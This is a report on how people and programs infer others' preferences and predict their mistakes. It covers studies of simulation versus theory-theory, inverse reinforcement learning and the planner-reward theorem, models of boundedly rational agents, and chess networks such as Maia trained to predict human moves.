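Liu, Ullman and McCoy (2019), in *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, asked 172 people online to compare a certain $100 with each of 40 lotteries, on a scale from 1 (the $100 is a lot better) to 5 (the lottery is a lot better), with 3 for no preference. Participants also predicted how an average participant would answer. For a 50% chance of $200, which has an expected value of $100, they rated their own preference at 2.56 on average but predicted 2.96 for others, so they were cautious themselves but expected others to be almost neutral. The choices were hypothetical, but participants gave similar answers when the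 question was reversed. They said a lottery with a 50% chance of winning would have to pay $267 to be as good as the certain $100, and estimated $210 for others.

Across the 40 lotteries, 47% of participants predicted that others would be reliably keener on the lottery than they were, and 14% predicted the opposite. The other 39% gave much the same answers for themselves and for others, as they would if they were projecting. People may differ in how they make these predictions, so a theory that fits the average could be wrong about many individuals.

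Predicting that others will be risk neutral looks like assuming that they are rational, at least if expected value is the right standard, and that would fit theory-theory. Hsee and Weber instead explain their results by feelings. A person deciding whether to gamble feels some fear of losing, and someone imagining a stranger in the same position feels less of it. If so, people may still be simulating others but leaving out the emotion. This explanation fits the finding that the error disappears when the target is vivid. Faro and Rottenstreich also found that the size of the error varied with how empathetic people said they were.

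### Working backwards from choices to preferences

Understanding what someone intends also requires reasoning in the other direction, from what they did to what they wanted. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, propose that people do this by assuming that others usually choose what they like best, and asking which preferences would make the observed choice likely. In their model, the total value of an option j is Uⱼ, and the probability that someone chooses it is

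P(choose j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all the available options. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality: people are more likely to choose better options, and their errors are random.

Suppose someone picks candy X over candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to her, and before seeing her choice you think each has a 40% chance of being worth 2. According to the formula, she would choose X about 46% of the time if it were worth 2, and about 25% of the time if it were worth 1. Bayes's rule then raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 40% to 56%. If she had instead taken a bag containing X and three other candies over a bag with only one candy, you would learn much less about X, because most people would take the bigger bag whatever X was worth to them.

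In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 such choices. One group ranked choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for candy X, and the other ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for shock X. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human ranking for candies and 0.90 for shocks, without any adjustment to fit the data. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) Jern and colleagues also tried a model that scored choices by surface features, such as how many options the person had passed up. On candy choices left out of its training, its average correlation was 0.77. The shock results were less clear, because a single feature was enough to match the main model for 21 of the 39 participants in the analysis.

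The results suggest that people expect others to be roughly rational, with occasional mistakes. In a third experiment, participants did not expect choosers always to pick the best option. Because the choosers in these experiments were imaginary, the results can't show whether people infer preferences correctly. They also don't show how people make the calculation. Someone could use a theory of choice, or run their own decision process with different preferences.

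An observer who reasons this way will misread systematic errors, as with the smoker who wants to quit. If an owner turns down $5 for a mug, the observer will take the refusal as evidence that the owner loves the mug or is holding out for more money. The disappointed traders in the mug study concluded that the owners were holding out for more money.

### How well simulation theorists can reply

Simulation theorists usually reply to Saxe that the decision process may work well, but people feed it the wrong information about the other person's situation. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, but objects that in other cases simulation theorists must also explain why the information is wrong in one particular way.

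Simulation theory can explain why the errors about the mugs run in one direction. Buyers all lack the experience of owning the mug, so they all underestimate the owners' prices. Missing fear could explain the mistakes about gambles in the same way, and people who only read about Milgram's experiment do not have the experimenter standing over them. Errors that run in one direction are therefore not enough to refute simulation theory. Short and Riggs, in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, also argue that simulation can account for systematic errors, both in adults who are too generous or too cynical about others and in children who fail tests of false belief.

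Goldman's explanation, that people fail to quarantine their own state, fits the mug studies well, because the students' estimates were too close to their own prices and giving agents a mug raised their offers. It fits the study of married couples much less well. If people who took responsibility even-handedly had been projecting, they would have expected the same of their spouses, but they expected the opposite. The explanation also fits the bead experiment poorly, since children who failed to set aside their own knowledge would have said green. The simplest explanation for both results is that the couples applied a general belief that spouses are self-serving, and the children a general belief that ignorant people are wrong.

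Projection therefore favours simulation theory, although a theory-theorist could say that people have a theory that others are like them. The tendency to overestimate others' rationality is weaker evidence for theory-theory than it appears, because simulation without feeling would produce much the same predictions. The clearest evidence for theory-theory comes from errors that match neither the predictor's own state nor the other person's.

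By 2003 Nichols and Stich had partly withdrawn their original argument. They now presumed that people use simulation where their predictions are accurate and some other method where they are not. Saxe disagreed, because people keep simple theories precisely when those theories usually work, so accurate predictions can come from a theory too. Predictions can also be accurate because errors cancel out. In *ABCs of principle-agent interactions*, Faro, Burson and Rottenstreich (2010) found that people predicting how others would value incentive pay could misjudge how likely an outcome was and make an opposite error about how much weight others would give that likelihood, and that the two errors sometimes cancelled out. Saxe suggests a compromise in which people use a theory to set up a simulation and correct it. This is consistent with all of her examples, but it gives up the claim that people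 understand each other without any theory.

### What the experiments can show about machines

People who share a bias can still fail to predict it in each other, even when they are students at the same university who differ only in whether they have just been given a mug. An AI with human biases would face the same difficulty. If it overvalued its possessions as people do but was bargaining for a buyer, it would still need to work out how an owner feels. If it instead estimated the owner's price by running its own decision process as a buyer, the estimate would be too low.

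It is harder to test whether people need to share a bias to predict it, because a comparison group without the bias is hard to find, so the evidence is only indirect. The agents with mugs made better offers when they were in the owner's position, which gives some support to the view that sharing a bias helps. But Van Boven and colleagues used earlier experiments to predict, before their first study, that owners would ask for more than buyers would pay and that both would underestimate the difference. A program with the results of those experiments could make the same prediction without owning anything, although it would have to apply them to new cases better than the students who had heard the lecture did.

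The experiments also give a reason to choose a machine's sources of information carefully. People's accounts of each other contain the errors described here, so a system that learned mainly from such accounts might conclude that reluctant sellers are greedy and that strangers bet according to the odds. Records of actual prices and bets could help it correct these errors.

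## Proofs and simulations of inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Records of what people buy, sell and bet show what they chose, but a system meant to help them also has to work out what they wanted. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a formal statement of how much an agent values each outcome, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

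Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a goal to pursue. A reward function is often a much shorter description than a copy of the behaviour, and it still applies in situations the person never faced. For example, a driver who wants to get home quickly and safely still wants that on unfamiliar roads, where a record of how they steered on familiar ones is little use.

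### Boltzmann rationality

To infer a reward function, a program needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which Jern and colleagues applied to single choices between bags of candy. For a series of choices, the probability that someone in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

where the sum covers every action b that is open to them. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a now and choose well afterwards. The number β sets how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

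Suppose a woman chooses cake over salad on 80% of her visits to a canteen. With two options and β set to 1, the formula implies that she values cake ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, units more than salad. If she actually wanted the salad and kept giving in to temptation, more observations would not reveal this, because the formula treats whatever people choose most often as what they value most.

### The planner-reward theorem

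Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what a program could learn if it did not assume in advance how rational the person was. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure, rational or flawed, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy π, a full list of what they would do in every situation:

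p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their imaginary program perfect knowledge of a person's policy, π, so it could predict everything the person would do. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

To keep the canteen example simple, suppose the woman now takes the cake every time. At least three pairs fit.

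| Explanation | What she values more | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Takes what she values most | Serving cake |
| Perfectly irrational salad-lover | Salad | Takes what she values least | Serving salad |
| Impulsive salad-lover | Salad | Takes what tempts her at the moment | Letting her order in advance |

More observations may not settle the matter. If she orders salad whenever she has to choose a day ahead, for example, the third explanation seems the best. But a rational person could behave the same way if she valued cake when choosing at the counter and salad when ordering ahead, and so could a perfectly irrational person with the opposite values. Watching someone in many different environments narrows down what they want in standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the program assumes that it knows how people plan, but it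 may not when how they plan is also unknown.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They argue that this preference selects the wrong pairs:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
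2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd pair that fits it. One such pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
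4. A realistic pair has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably more complex.

In the first absurd pair, the woman wants nothing and takes the cake mechanically. In the second, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the signs cancel, and barely lengthens the description. The rational cake-lover and the perfectly irrational salad-lover therefore have almost equally simple descriptions.

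Guessing wrong could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper with no other information does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

The fourth step of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of that bias must explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in each individual. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors without finding one. This suggests that no simple way exists, but doesn't prove it.

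### Normative assumptions and the information argument

A program can favour the explanation that the person is an impulsive salad-lover only if it makes a normative assumption, such as that people's plans express what they want better than their impulses do. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot, by itself, establish how they ought to be.

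Armstrong later put the point more simply in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone. Similarly, knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't tell you whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. The missing information has to come from normative assumptions.

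One commenter doubted the premise because human behaviour contains a great deal of information, much of which we normally treat as irrelevant to what people believe and want. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that mentions biases. I find the reply convincing, because no record of behaviour, however detailed, shows which choices were mistakes.

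*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) shows where the assumption enters. It models a person as two systems, a fast one that values immediate pleasure and a slow one that values long-term goals. For a person on a diet, the fast system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the slow system values them at −1 and 1. The slow system makes the final choice, but overruling the fast one takes effort, which subtracts ψ (psi) from the chosen option's value for each unit of pleasure given up. The donut is then worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

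The person chooses differently for tomorrow because the fast system discounts the future more steeply. Suppose that a day's delay multiplies the fast system's values by 0.5 and the slow system's by 0.9, and that ψ is 3. Today the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie −2, so the person chooses the donut. For tomorrow, the donut is worth −0.9 and the smoothie 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, so the person chooses the smoothie. This person eats donuts but orders smoothies in advance, much like the impulsive salad-lover.

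Peysakhovich shows that an analyst who treats such a person as rational can misread their goals and recommend changes that make them worse off. He points out that his model clearly determines what makes them better off, provided the slow system's values are the person's true values. That is a normative assumption. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut counts just as much could accept all his equations and reach a different conclusion.

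### Sharing a standard without sharing the mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives some support to the view that an AI needs a human framework to understand people. The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. An AI would need similar assumptions to reach similar judgments. If it had perfect data on the canteen but no assumptions about temptation, it would have no reason to think the woman really wanted the salad.

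However, adopting a human view of what counts as a mistake is different from making the mistake. Someone who dislikes cake can still accept that people who give in to temptation are acting against their own wishes. An AI that took the cake as often as she did would be no closer to knowing whether this was a mistake, because it would face the same question about its own behaviour.

Sharing her biases could also help the AI simulate her. If it assumed that her planner was like its own, it could try out different reward functions and see which led it to take the cake. Simulation theorists think people do this, and it gets around the theorem because it fixes the planner in advance. But her behaviour can't establish the further assumption that she decides as the AI does, and the AI could fix the planner equally well by using a description of how she decides.

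There is also more than one human view an AI could adopt. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. An AI's designers would have to decide whose standards to use, and whether to use the standards people hold before or after hearing such arguments.

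Armstrong suggests that an AI which already understood human concepts might need only a pointer, such as an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong replied that it would not, but that it would probably come closer than other approaches and could be refined. Gigerenzer would object that many responses classed as biases in this research are sensible, so an AI that trusted the research would pick up its errors. Even so, the AI would get its standards from reading and would not need to be subject to anchoring or loss aversion itself.

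### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem applies to programs that assume nothing about human rationality, but developers can build programs that do make assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that people come reasonably close to achieving their goals. This rules out the perfectly irrational salad-lover, but it doesn't show whether someone is a rational cake-lover or an impulsive salad-lover, which a real assistant would have to decide.

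Other objections concern the measure of simplicity. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the right pair could be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, but they show that counting it makes little difference, since a planner that ignores the reward function runs about as fast as the behaviour it describes. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the standard absurd pairs, but it should still allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

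Another possible way to infer a person's goals is to examine the mental procedure that produces their behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the cards. Her move is the same in both cases, but the procedure behind it is different, so someone who could read that procedure might be able to tell which goal she had. They would first have to work out which parts of her brain represented the odds and which represented Bob's manner, since nothing in the brain labels them.

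Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised much the same problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a computer with unlimited power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The table would include everything the person would say if asked. Asking questions is still useful, but saying "I wish I'd had the salad" is also behaviour, and a program needs some reason to trust that statement more than the person's choice of cake.

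Christiano thinks that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains, where people come close to behaving rationally. Inferring what a driver wants from a trip across town may well work, but he doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also explains that better predictions won't solve the problem, because a program that models someone's behaviour more accurately only gets better at imitating them, mistakes included. To do better than they would, it has to identify which parts of the behaviour to leave out, which is why he calls the model of error "the main affair."

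In this report's terms, a system can reproduce every human bias without identifying what people want. Christiano is more pessimistic. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be as hard as describing all their behaviour, and he suspects cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined.

### Programs that build in a model of error

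Several research groups have written normative assumptions into programs and compared the results with human judgment. Evans and colleagues used a small map with two donut stores, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. Alice sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the cafe. Both discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a nearby donut can briefly outweigh a better meal further on. Beth is "sophisticated" because she foresees that she will be tempted, while Alice, who doesn't, is "naive".

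The program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and random error, and calculates how likely each would have been to take the observed route. If the noodle shop is closed, for instance, it includes the possibility that Beth was heading there without knowing this. In one test, the same person went to a donut store twice and to the cafe once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as random error.

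When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the person liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without that evidence, other participants more often explained the routes by tastes or mistaken beliefs. The results show that a program can treat the most frequent choice as a lapse, and that many people do the same, but such simple maps leave considerable doubt.

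Some mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches a maze for a gem behind locked doors, where each key works only once. This person plans a few steps, carries them out and plans again. The number of options they consider before acting is random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. As a result, they may use their only key to get closer to a gem and then find that they can't open the last door.

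An observing program starts with many guesses about the person's goal and current plan, extends each guess as the person moves, and discards those that no longer fit. It can often identify the gem someone wanted even if they never reach it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program outperformed a standard method based on Boltzmann rationality and often needed far less computing, because the standard method must work out the best course of action for every possible goal in advance.

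This program comes close to simulation, since it runs a limited planner with different goals to find which one produces the observed moves. But the planner is part of the program's model of the other person. The program doesn't choose any actions of its own, so by Stich and Nichols's standard it uses a theory rather than simulation.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to cover slips of action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and momentary confusion about the goal. In the first experiment, people watched 16 journeys through mazes with gems and locked doors and judged which gem the traveller wanted. The model's judgments correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of the 18 people in the analysis. In one maze, the traveller wasted a key on the first of two doors in front of a red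 gem. People immediately inferred that she wanted the red gem, and the model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model instead gave more weight to a yellow gem, because that was the only gem she could still reach.

In a second experiment, the simulated person spelled words with lettered blocks, and the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with those of 27 people. When the blocks spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred that the goal was "pear", while the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which was fewer moves away. Random error is still an adequate description of some mistakes, since the Boltzmann model matched people well when planning mistakes lasted only a move or two, and slightly better than the full model on slips of action in the maze.

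These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 people to guess what an agent was building from the parts it had collected so far. Participants tended to favour goals with a plan that was easy to foresee, even when the agent's route made another goal more likely. A model that included this bias had a correlation of 0.92 with people's judgments, compared with 0.77 for one that considered every plan. The researchers chose tasks on which the two models would disagree, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a program can score higher on tests like these by reproducing the observers' bias, even though that bias may make it worse at identifying what the agent is trying to build.

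### Learning biases from data

Someone had to choose in advance which errors these programs would look for, and a poor choice can do harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She has underestimated how long the work would take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. A program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoyed writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

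They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict a simulated person's route from a map and a reward function. The simulated person might be short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They could then use the network to work backwards from a new route to the reward function that best explained it. To get around the planner-reward theorem, they assumed that people plan in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that people plan reasonably well or that the program is given people's goals for some of the tasks. Without one of these two additional assumptions, training could have produced a model of a person who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it.

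Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Even when the program was given some of the rewards, the problem was very difficult. Shah and colleagues concluded that programs would need a mixture of data and known human biases "at least for the foreseeable future".

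That conclusion was about the neural networks of 2019. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) again starts from tasks in which the rewards are known, but proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first modelling how people plan. This removes the need to list biases but keeps the normative assumption, because somebody still has to say what people wanted in the training examples.

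### When biased behaviour reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in simulations that it is often easier to work out what a biased person wants than what a perfectly rational person wants, although they had expected the opposite. They used simulated people because nobody can check a program's conclusions against a real person's true reward function.

They began with the Bellman equation, which defines how good a situation is for someone who plans perfectly:

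V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to a new situation s′. The reward for that step is r, and γ (gamma), a number below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. A rational planner repeats this calculation, called a Bellman update, until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues created different biases by changing one part of this update at a time.

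| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| max (take the best action) | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann rationality |
| P (probabilities) | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| r (reward) | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| + (adding up rewards) | The largest reward counts, not the total | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
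| γ (discounting) | Later rewards lose value faster | Short-sightedness |

They then generated short records of behaviour in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. A program that knew the person's bias used Bayes's rule to infer which reward function had produced the behaviour. With the longest records, the program did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Optimism of a certain strength helped the most.

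In the cake example, if the woman were perfectly rational and liked cake even slightly more than salad, she would take it every time, and nobody could tell a slight preference from a strong one. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula, choosing cake 80% of the time means she values it 1.39 units more than salad, while choosing it 60% of the time means a difference of only 0.41. An observer who knows what kind of errors she makes can therefore use them to infer how strong her preference is.

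Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In one grid, a large reward lay beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller one was close by. Rational travellers always headed for the large reward, so an observer couldn't tell from their route whether they valued the smaller one at all. Short-sighted travellers went to the smaller one whenever it had any value to them.

Chan and colleagues also tested a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their preferences. The program inferring those preferences had an average error of 1.383 (lower is better), compared with 1.386 for treating all four sets as equally likely. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. This made the drivers' preferences easier to tell apart, and the error fell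 to 0.690.

They explain this in general terms using mutual information, which measures how much someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward function. They prove that there are environments in which rational behaviour provides no information about the reward function, while some kind of irrational behaviour identifies it exactly. In some environments, Boltzmann rationality is enough to identify it. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, and the simulations cover only small environments and simple driving. Human biases also come in mixtures, and no experimenter knows their exact strengths.

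The simulations also count against the claim that understanding a biased person logically requires sharing the bias. In the random environments, the program made its best inferences about optimistic people while applying Bayes's rule exactly. A defender of the claim can answer that the researchers gave the program a perfect description of the bias, which no AI will have for real people.

### The cost of a wrong model of people

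When Chan and colleagues made a program assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about their goals. If a short-sighted traveller walks to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that she values the two about equally. The loss from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases when the program had the right model.

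However, an approximate description of the bias was often enough. In many cases the program did better than it did with the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, treating someone who ignored everything beyond a certain point as someone who discounted the future steeply, or the reverse.

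This finding gives some support to the practical case for shared biases. An AI that was short-sighted in roughly the way people are, and assumed that they were like itself, could do better than one that treated their errors as random. But in these simulations the improvement came only from including a description of this short-sightedness in the program's model of the person, so an unbiased AI with the same description would do equally well.

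People's errors also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning about human errors assume a person keeps behaving the same way, and studies people who are still learning. A newcomer to the canteen may choose the cake for a month because she hasn't tried the salad. After she tries it and switches, a program that assumes fixed habits would have to treat either her first month's choices or all her later ones as mistakes.

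## Chess programs trained to predict human mistakes

Chess avoids much of this difficulty because almost everyone who plays a rated game wants to win. Chess engines, programs that search for the strongest move, also provide a standard of good play, since they have been better than any human for about twenty years. Researchers can therefore measure how well a program predicts people's mistakes and, separately, how well it plays.

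### Maia and the engines

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine neural networks, all called Maia, to predict the moves people made in chess games, whether or not those moves were good. The games came from the free website Lichess, where a player's rating rises with a win and falls with a loss. The average rating was 1525. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

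On new games, the Maia networks predicted the human move between 46% and 52.9% of the time. Stockfish, the computer champion at the time, matched 33 to 41% of people's moves, and Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated close to those it trained on, while no version of either engine was particularly accurate for players of one level.

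Chess sites usually make an engine easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. The resulting mistakes differ from the ones people make, so they don't help the engine predict human moves. Of the versions of Stockfish tested, the one that searched furthest was the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players.

Engines match many human moves simply because many human moves are good. All the programs tended to be less accurate when people played badly, but Maia was nearly always more accurate than Leela, even on blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a blunder as a move that cuts a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Given the position, the players' ratings and the clock times, it was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score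 50%, far better than Maia. For positions that many people had reached, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those people would blunder. Blunders evidently cluster in certain positions, which makes them more like biases than random noise.

When Maia plays on Lichess, it makes the move it predicts a person would make, so it makes human mistakes. The blunder network doesn't choose moves, so it represents human error without sharing it. It still predicted blunders better than the networks that play like people.

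### Maia's successors

In *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a single network takes both players' ratings as inputs. It correctly predicted 53.25% of human moves on average, compared with 51.39% for the best of the original networks on the same test. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The nine original networks might predict that players at one level would find a good move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it again. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of cases for Maia-2, compared with only 1% for the original networks.

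A single network can now predict both a beginner's mistake and a stronger player's better move, depending on the ratings it is given. Since changing one rating is enough to remove the beginner's mistakes from its predictions, the network itself does not seem to have the beginner's weaknesses.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast games.

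| Program | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (2026) builds on Maia-3 and calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. No program could match close to 100% of human moves, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the match rate because it counts only a single predicted move and ignores how much people vary.

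Monroe and colleagues also trained a network with the same design on Leela's games against itself. This network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that playing well and predicting people need not conflict. The result shows that one design suits both tasks, but the two networks learned from different games, so it doesn't show that a single trained network can do both.

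Maia's developers left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which is when people play worst. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves and gave their network the clock times. They compared it with a version trained the same way but without clock times. In positions where players had almost run out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with clock times on 11.4%, and the one without them on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the same positions but changed the clock times and recent thinking times to those of an unhurried game, the blunder rate of the network with clock times fell to 9.0%.

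Dziwniel and Lu's network can predict how people play when they are short of time without being short of time itself, as long as its input includes how much time they have left. Students in the mug experiments, by contrast, found it hard to predict owners' prices without a mug of their own.

Information about earlier moves and the clock can also improve predictions. *Otter* (2026) describes a program that matched 55.23% of human moves with this information, while a version given only the current position matched 47.61%. According to *Matilda*, retraining Maia on a single player's games improved its match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. The newer method in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, which starts from players similar to the new one, needs only about 20. It relies on the many available records of other chess players, whereas simulation theorists think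 that people start from themselves when they try to understand someone new.

### Why an imitator can outplay the people it copies

A program that learns only from weak players can sometimes play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Lichess games by players rated no higher than a set limit. The networks saw only the moves and results, and learned to predict what came next. Two networks, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

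The first two networks did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a program chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Close to 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

Suppose there are two moves to choose from, and each of five players independently has a 0.6 probability of finding the better one. The probability that at least three of them find it is

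10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

so the majority does better than any one player. Now suppose that the worse move seems to win a piece for nothing, and this illusion lowers each player's probability of being right to 0.4. The majority is then right with a probability of only 0.32, which is worse than a single player. With 101 players, the two probabilities become about 0.98 and 0.02.

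A network that learned these proportions perfectly and always chose the most likely move would always be right in the first position and always wrong in the second, where people are wrong only 60% of the time. Imitation can therefore remove scattered errors, but it keeps common ones, which include biases, and can even make them more frequent. When Zhang and colleagues write about removing human "biases", they mean tendencies that differ from player to player.

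Their other results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which would be expected if the main benefit were avoiding occasional blunders. They suggest that the third network failed to surpass the players it was trained on because their moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may be like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but they think the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, although they could measure it only in common positions, mostly from the beginning and end of games. They also say that their experiments show "just denoising of errors" and give no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond a human expert.

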